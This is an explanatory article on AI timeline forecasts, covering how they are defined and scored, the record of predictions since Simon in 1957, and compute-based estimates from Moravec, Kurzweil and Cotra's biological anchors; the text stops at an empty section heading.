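# Short-timeline AI forecasts and their track record: superhuman coding and science within a decade

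## What a timeline forecast says and how it can be scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. Researchers have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and executives, economists and professional forecasters now do too. Their dates differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring survey in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) in 2050, if it comes this century. That November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would likely arrive in 2027. The gap is partly due to disagreement about how fast AI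 is improving, but the two groups also forecast different events under different conditions. Checking a forecast requires knowing the event and conditions as well as the date.

### One forecast, several dates

A complete forecast divides 100 percent probability among all the possible dates and the possibility that the event never happens. A single date summarizes that distribution. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance of having happened, and the mode is the most likely year. An 80 percent interval leaves a 10 percent chance that the event happens before the interval starts and a 10 percent chance that it happens after the interval ends or never happens.

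These numbers can be far apart. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives an example, using a distribution published by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo is usually counted among those who expect advanced AI soon. His forecast was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of the event by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The peak comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. The event cannot happen in the past and might well happen soon, but a long, thin tail of slower outcomes stretches across the following decades. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote the paper, also divided the probability by US presidential term, with 28 percent in the current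 term, 35 in the next, 13 in the one after that, and 24 in all later terms together. Ord argues that a minister who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five, and would be badly misinformed about what Kokotajlo believes.

Newspapers have made roughly this mistake. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That year had been Kokotajlo's median when drafting began in early 2024. By publication it was only the group's most likely year, or mode, and the median dates for AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. Nine months later several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, reported that the group had pushed back its date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that the newspapers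 had compared the old mode with the output of a new computer model run with every uncertain input at its middle value. Such a run can give a date well away from the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

Suppose a forecaster's median is the end of 2028, and 2028 ends without the event. The forecaster gave that outcome even odds, so it counts against the forecast about as much as one toss of tails counts against a coin being fair. But it can modestly favour a rival forecast. If a rival had given the event only a 10 percent chance by the same date, the outcome was 90 percent likely under the rival's forecast and 50 percent likely under the forecaster's. Someone who had trusted both equally should now favour the rival by 9 to 5. The original forecast is in serious doubt only if the far end of its interval passes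 without the event.

### Which event

The AI Futures Project has built the most explicit sequence of milestones, and many people now use its terms. Lifland and Jurkovic, in *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimate when the superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Under their exact definition, the company could use 5 percent of its computing budget to run thirty times as many copies as it has human research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best of them. The group later switched to a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead define in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company has one once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

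Besides writing code, research requires choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean, a skill that AI researchers call research taste. A superhuman AI researcher has enough of this skill that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The next level, top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from AI research to law and accounting. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) adds a final level, superintelligence, which is an AI twice as far ahead of the best humans as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

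AGI does not refer to a fixed milestone. The AI Futures Project uses the term only loosely, for the whole set of milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a strict definition. The AI must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Transformative AI is defined by its effects. The researcher Ajeya Cotra described it in 2020 as AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Ord uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

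The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other things a timeline could forecast, including the time until AI has some particular capability, until it changes something in the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer alter the course of events. Even careful record-keepers mix these different targets. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians includes a November 2020 entry that was about a "point of no return" and a 2023 entry about the automation of 99 percent of fully remote jobs.

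The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. These answers are 69 years apart, even though the first event, read literally, nearly implies the second, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether the surveyors named a year and asked for a probability or named a probability and asked for a year.

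Tighter definitions make a forecast easier to score but can make it less useful for planning. A reader of Ord's essay objected that nobody will agree on when an AI "could take over", so a date for it is almost impossible to check. Ord replied that a crisp substitute such as "99 percent of remote jobs" makes the forecast depend on the last 1 percent. Those may include jobs that people keep because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little bearing on when a government needs to be ready. Both points seem right, and the milestones that matter most for planning tend to be the hardest to score.

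### Scoring a probability

The standard tool comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters at the US Weather Bureau to announce something other than what they believed. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the forecast probability, and let x be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is

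(p − x)²

averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores ran from 0 to 2. In his example ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. Forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain every time, which matched how often it rained, would have scored 0.42.)

In an invented example, Ada gives a 10 percent chance that an AI will pass a certain exam this year, and Ben gives 60 percent. The AI passes, so Ada scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the AI had failed, Ada would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.36. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 on every question, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline.

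Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

One exam cannot show whether Ada is a bad forecaster, because events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten. Suppose she and Ben gave the same answers on ten such questions and exactly one event occurred. Ada would average 0.09 and Ben a worse 0.34, but a judge who had looked only at the exam would have ranked Ben higher. Forecasters who nearly agree are even harder to rank. Lifland and colleagues called a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 likely, while Mowshowitz put it under 50 percent, "but not so far under". Forecasts of, say, 55 and 45 percent would fit those views, and would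 score about 0.20 and 0.30 if such an AI arrived that year.

Adding more questions improves a test of AI forecasts only so much, because the outcomes tend to be correlated. Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had all expected too little progress. When a single surprise moves every outcome in the same direction, fifty resolved questions provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones would.

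Most forecasting questions resolved so far concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that someone who thinks benchmark scores are a poor guide to general ability can expect them to climb quickly and still expect AGI to take decades. How well the scores reflect general ability is a crucial point of disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a prominent defender of long timelines. A run of good benchmark forecasts from either of them would not help settle it.

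Many predictions come with no probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* observes that some of the AI company's statements sound like better-than-even odds ("we expect") and others do not, so a miss could count heavily against Anthropic or only slightly. Scenarios are also hard to score because their authors don't expect every detail to come true. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo measured the pace of progress by comparing how far each quantity had moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move. In February 2026 they estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. The February estimate averaged over categories of predictions; averaging over individual predictions already gave 75 percent.

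### Forecasts with conditions attached

Many timelines apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed no pandemic, nuclear war or other large catastrophe, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Their group was less clear in some later forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that their supplementary materials had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of them had been assuming there would be none. They decided that all their future forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which they think is more informative than guessing how much slowing will occur. There is a good case for that choice, because a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what happens if it does not. The November forecast was accompanied by a call for such a pause.

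A forecast that assumes no slowdown is harder to score, because if a slowdown happens, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. The November forecast assumes no "substantial" deliberate slowdown, and if companies ease off a little, people will argue over whether that was substantial. A date that assumes no slowdown is also earlier than the matching unconditional date. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60 percent chance by 2028 without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 25 percent chance of happening. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10, or 47.5 percent, so the unconditional median falls after 2028.

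The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 carries a condition too. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that a majority of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The dates apply only in that case: 2050 at the median, with a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying through gives about 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so even odds fall somewhere between those years. (This is approximate, since medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

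### The argument for short timelines

Most recent short timelines have three parts: a measured trend in AI ability, a threshold on that trend that represents the milestone, and a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and steepens the trend. Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026 show how the first two parts yield a date. He estimated that AI was making software engineers at leading AI companies 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that a 20-fold speedup would correspond to an automated coder. Going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028 before any feedback. All three parts can be disputed. Trends can change, and thresholds are largely guesswork. When Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend in the length of tasks AI can finish, Lifland set the threshold for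 a superhuman coder at tasks that take a human ten years, and Jurkovic set it at six weeks. The feedback may be weak if new ideas get harder to find or if experiments have to wait for scarce chips. Different choices about these parts give different dates, as in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) from METR, a group that tests AI systems.

### The ten cases

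The record has ten cases. The first is the set of predictions made between 1957 and 1993, starting with the ten-year forecasts of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. The second covers forecasts based on the growth of computing power, and the third covers surveys of researchers and forecasting tournaments. The fourth covers predictions about mathematics, from school contests to the Riemann hypothesis. The fifth is the dates company leaders have given for general intelligence and automated science. The sixth is one of their predictions, that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, which is specific enough to treat separately. The seventh is the trend in the length of tasks AI can finish, the eighth is the 2027 scenario and its many revisions, and the ninth is the 2026 finding that AI is speeding up AI research. The tenth covers predictions that AI progress would be slow, which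 also have dates and outcomes.

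## The first predictions, 1957 to 1993

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that the world now contained machines that think, learn and create. He had prepared the address with Allen Newell, and they published it the next year. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) made four predictions for the ten years after the address. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about the characteristics of such programs.

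Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the reasoning. Operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, could handle only well-structured problems, which can be stated numerically and solved by a known method. Executives make most of their important decisions with heuristics instead, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing an answer. Simon believed that he and Newell had learned to program a computer to do the same. Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, which they wrote with J. C. Shaw to search for proofs of theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Other groups had a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played fair checkers, and several that knew the rudiments of chess. The ILLIAC computer at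 the University of Illinois composed music. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were still very few. He based his forecast on these programs and his impression of how fast the research was moving, since he had no measured trend to extend.

### How the four predictions fared

The chess prediction came true 29 and a half years late, in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, noted that this was not an official title match, though few doubted that Kasparov was the best human player. Simon had already conceded the miss in an interview with Stewart (1994), *Herbert A. Simon*, saying that it would take 40 years instead of 10, which turned out to be about six months too long. He said he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess that never came. According to a compilation of his remarks in Vox's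 *Article* (2003), he blamed slow machines instead. Slow machines are probably the better explanation. Simon and Newell's own chess program considered a few promising moves, as a person does, and a ten-year-old beat it. By 1994 the best programs examined 50 million positions before each move.

Simon told Stewart that the other three predictions had all come true within ten years, but the 1957 wording does not support him. The nearest match Sullivan could think of for the theorem prediction was from 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The program proved the theorem but did not discover it, since Herbert Robbins had posed the question. Even if it counts, the prediction came true 29 years late. Someone who wants a theorem that most mathematicians would call important might say the prediction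 did not come true until 2026, when AI settled several famous conjectures.

Simon's evidence for the music prediction was that he had played recordings of two ILLIAC compositions to several professional musicians, without identifying the pieces, and they told him they found the music aesthetically interesting. The prediction required critics to find considerable aesthetic value, which is a higher standard. Simon had also mentioned in the 1957 address that a competent judge found ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting, so by his later test the prediction had come true before he made it. There is no agreed date for when the prediction came true as originally worded.

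Simon conceded only that one could quibble about the word "most" in his prediction that most theories in psychology would be written as computer programs. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe a much slower uptake. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies still ran no simulations of thinking in 1969, although its co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach. In the mid-1960s its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, about a decade after Simon's deadline. Accepting that idea also falls short of writing most theories as programs, and on a strict reading the prediction never came true.

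In an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He had attached no probabilities to them. If he had given each one 90 percent, his own count of three hits and one miss would result in a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by giving each one 50 percent. Four misses would result in a score of 0.81.

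### Forecasts of general intelligence

Critics most often quote a different sentence against Simon, his claim that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. Many writers cite it from a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. This seems too generous, because people can keep a comparative advantage even in work that machines are able to do. Simon's claim about what machines would be capable of therefore still covered all human work. It failed in 1980, and it is still false for much manual work.

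In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good made an argument that people still use. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument contains no date and doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than the one before. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, the process slows down.

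Good's dates came from elsewhere, and he revised them several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives 1972 to 1989. This assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he said 1978, at a cost of about 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten. He reasoned that the hard step was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's brain would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. The 1965 paper said an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. It relied on a theory of how groups of brain cells store memories and meanings, since Good thought that designers would first have to understand more about the brain or about thought. By 1970 his date was 1994,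 plus or minus ten years, a range that ended in 2004.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, made vaguer predictions. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime; he died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that machines would be able to do all but a few kinds of intellectual work within a generation. He pointed to programs that played games, learned to play them, worked on abstract mathematics and handled sentences in ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his prediction had failed by the mid-1990s. One could argue that it holds today, about thirty years late.

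A much more extreme forecast is also attributed to Minsky. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach described watching demonstrations that never took place. Muehlhauser found that the article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this is from 1981. It is therefore uncertain what Minsky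 expected in 1970, and the quotation should not count as his.

After that, researchers mostly stopped giving dates. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz, all based on the growth of computing power. AI boomed again in the early 1980s, but the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply the rules of a human specialist in a narrow field. One of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated 40 million dollars a year by 1986. Senior researchers who remembered the 1960s introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where they warned colleagues against overselling.

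In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge said he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He thought it might come through AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. The first three depended on better hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge cited Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years and, to be more specific, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (2010). His thirty years ran out in 2023, but the window has four years left, and his is the only forecast from this period that could still come true on time.

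### Dreyfus and the other doubters

The best-known critic at the time was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Dreyfus held that skilled people pick out what matters in a situation without working through explicit rules, so programs made of such rules would do well on simplified problems and then stall. This happened in the 1970s, when researchers found that their demonstrations would not extend to larger and messier tasks. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus unconvincing but judged the 1965 report largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Few AI researchers of the day had responded to it, and those who did often misrepresented it.

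Dreyfus made much of the chess program that lost to a ten-year-old, but shortly afterwards he lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Simon was still bringing up that loss in 1994. Dreyfus also thought that strong chess needed a human kind of intuition, and Deep Blue played it without any. Simon's side misjudged chess too. Many early researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thinking, but Deep Blue could do almost nothing else. Dreyfus also wrote carelessly, often calling something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the 1960s. Today's AI runs on digital computers, which refutes what he wrote, but it learns from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote down, so his claim about 1960s methods still stands.

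Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, and he judged its pace better than Simon or Minsky did. At a 1961 panel he suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which large groups of components share each function and no single part has an easily described job, which fairly describes a modern neural network. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from imitating nerve cells within a decade or two, and that machines smarter than people were a long way off. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who told the 1961 panel he was no expert on computers, was even more sceptical. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM machine would eventually be able to read, and Pierce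 asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

### Ninety-five predictions

The belief that AI is always twenty years away owes much to one data set. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered 257 predictions made since 1950 from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used them in *How We're Predicting AI*. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range (2040 for "2030 to 2050") and the 50 percent year if the forecaster gave one. He did not adjust the dates of forecasts for somewhat weaker or stronger AI.

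The predicted dates differed, often by fifty years. The most common forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This range included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions. They also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little evidence that they do. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected end of life.

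They had reasons to expect poor forecasts. Research on expertise finds that people develop good judgment where they get quick feedback, which forecasters of human-level AI don't get. Forecasting is also harder if AI needs new insights as well as "grind", a large amount of predictable work. Their example of an insight that is very hard to date in advance was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859.

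The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning someone's expert intuition rather than a model or an argument. Several people, including Good and Moravec, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Armstrong redid the count with people sorted by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. Half of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead.

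So the groups do differ, but each is very small, and a difference between them doesn't show which is more accurate. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and argued that the case against the experts still held because of their disagreement with each other, their past failures and the psychology of expertise. The disagreement does show that many individual forecasts must be far off, but the middle of the range could still be about right.

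### Who makes predictions

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also cleaned the data in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, removing duplicates, survey results and forecasts that were not about general AI, and adding a few missing ones, which left 65. All six forecasts made before 1980 predicted a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance one time in 64. Forecasts from before and after 2000 place AI about equally far ahead. The founders were therefore optimistic, though the evidence for this is only six predictions.

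The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the 65 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had paid for the search, one of its founders belonged to the futurist circle, and Kruel's interviews appeared mostly on a website MIRI had created. Contractors who knew other people might have found quite different forecasts.

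A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median date was about 2014, which was too early, but by much less than Simon's or Good's predictions. The largest group, which said more than 50 years, has not been proved wrong.

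Neither the people who enter a field nor those in it who make public forecasts are typical. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar groups and found that about half the surveys gave later dates than the statements did, with a gap on the order of a decade. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that the preference for publishing exciting dates makes forecasts less than a decade too early, and that optimists' tendency to become AI researchers adds around two decades. These are rough guesses about forecasts made before 2015. Doubters were also less likely to give a date. Shannon and Pierce named no year, so a collection of dated predictions leaves them out.

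## Forecasts from the growth of computing power

Vinge based his window on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and other forecasters have used that trend to calculate a date. They estimate how much computation human-level intelligence needs, extend the trend in the price of computing, and find the year when someone can afford the required amount. The price trend is fairly easy to measure, but nobody can measure the required computation until the AI exists. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra all used estimates based on biology instead.

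### The speed of a brain

Moravec began with the retina because vision programs already did some of the same work. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations per second to match a retina, and scaled this up to about 10 trillion (10¹³) for the whole brain. If computing kept getting cheaper at the same rate, a supercomputer would reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) counts this as a forecast of AGI in 2010. By 1999, Moravec had moved the date to 2040.

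Most of that delay was for software. In 1998 Moravec expected robots to progress from the abilities of a lizard to those of a mouse, a monkey and finally a person, at about a decade per step. He also raised his estimate of the brain's speed tenfold, to 10¹⁴ operations per second, but this added only about five years at the rate computers were then improving. Japan's Earth Simulator passed his earlier estimate of 10¹³ operations per second in 2002, eight years ahead of his forecast, but nobody had a program that would make it intelligent.

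In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed around 2020. By 2029, he expected a machine to pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges take it for a person. He allowed the years in between for developing the software, which he thought would come largely from studying the brain. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also predicted AGI in the late 2020s at around the same time.

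The hardware half of Kurzweil's forecast was wrong. A $700 graphics card of 2020 did about 3 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, several hundred times fewer than he had forecast for that price. AI also developed without a detailed copy of the brain, which he had expected to be the source of its software. Yet his date of 2029 is close to many current forecasts. If it turns out to be right, that will be partly luck, because he was wrong about both the hardware and the software.

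### Cotra's biological anchors

A neural network gets its abilities from training, in which a computer uses a huge number of examples to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training takes far more computation than running the finished network for a few seconds, so people may have computers as fast as a brain long before they can afford to train a network to match one. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single additions or multiplications). The largest published training run at the time, for a StarCraft-playing system called AlphaStar, had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million.

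For her main estimates she used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × D

where F is the computation the model performs per second of human-speed thinking, H is the number of such seconds in each training example, and D is the number of examples. Cotra's post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) carries a summary by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that goes through the middle values. The brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra raised this to 10¹⁶ for F, mainly because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. If the model resembled the networks of 2020, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Published experiments suggested that the examples needed grow roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which put D at about 10¹³. Multiplying F by D gives 10²⁹, so training takes 10²⁹ × H. Cotra's own result was about ten times higher, probably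 because she combined whole probability distributions instead of middle values.

H, the effective horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It might be one second for predicting the next word and months or years for learning to run a research project. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the possible horizons into three ranges and added three anchors that bypass some or all of the formula. The table gives her weights, with the median requirements from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

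| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | H between 1 second and 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with H of a year or more | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
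| Long horizon | H between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lowest and highest estimates are each a rate of computation multiplied by a length of time. A brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds), only ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar. Cotra adjusted this figure upward but still gave it little weight, because if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. For the same reason, she ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP for every anchor and lowered the probability of those below 10²⁷. For the highest estimate, she estimated that our ancestors' nervous systems together performed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, which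 comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP over a billion years.

Cotra called the long horizon the "naive" default because it assumes that a model learns long tasks only by practising long tasks. She gave the medium horizon more weight because she expected researchers to find shortcuts, such as breaking a long task into pieces. Shah adopted most of the report but dropped the genome anchor, because he saw no reason for a model with so few parameters to follow the same data trend. His median forecast was about 2055.

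### From a requirement to a date

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. She based that ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the FLOP required every two to three years, up to a total reduction by a factor of 10 to 100,000, depending on the anchor. Forecasters now combine hardware and algorithms in a single quantity, effective compute, which is the computation used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

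The model's probability for a given year is the chance that the compute requirement is below what the biggest spender could buy. In 2030, that developer would spend about $6 billion. Cotra's spreadsheet starts with 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 and quadruples this by 2030, so the developer could buy about 10²⁸ FLOP. Ten years of better algorithms would make this equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2020 standards. That is well above the lifetime anchor's median but several hundred times below the short-horizon median. The probability for 2030 therefore includes most of the lifetime anchor's 5 percent weight, along with the low ends of some other distributions. Epoch AI gives the total as about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The probability rises by an average of 2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.6 a year after that, when spending and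 efficiency reach their limits.

The median year in which someone could afford the training run was 2052. The AI itself could come later if developers lacked the right data, or if a regulation or catastrophe stopped the research. It could come earlier if they found a cheaper route, or built a lopsided model that changed the world while remaining worse than people at some things. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancelled out and rounded her median to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

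In a simplified calculation, the forecast date depends more on the rate of algorithmic progress than on the initial compute requirement. The calculation uses only the medium horizon, ignores the ceilings, and assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years. By 2025 the requirement has fallen from 3 × 10³⁴ to 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP, while a billion dollars buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 19 million times too little. Each year spending grows 1.41 times, FLOP per dollar 1.32 times and algorithmic efficiency 1.32 times. Together these increase effective compute about 2.5 times a year, which closes the gap in late 2043. A requirement ten times larger would delay the date by only 2.6 years, to 2046. If algorithmic efficiency had instead tripled every year since 2020, the date would be 2032.

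### Cotra's later dates

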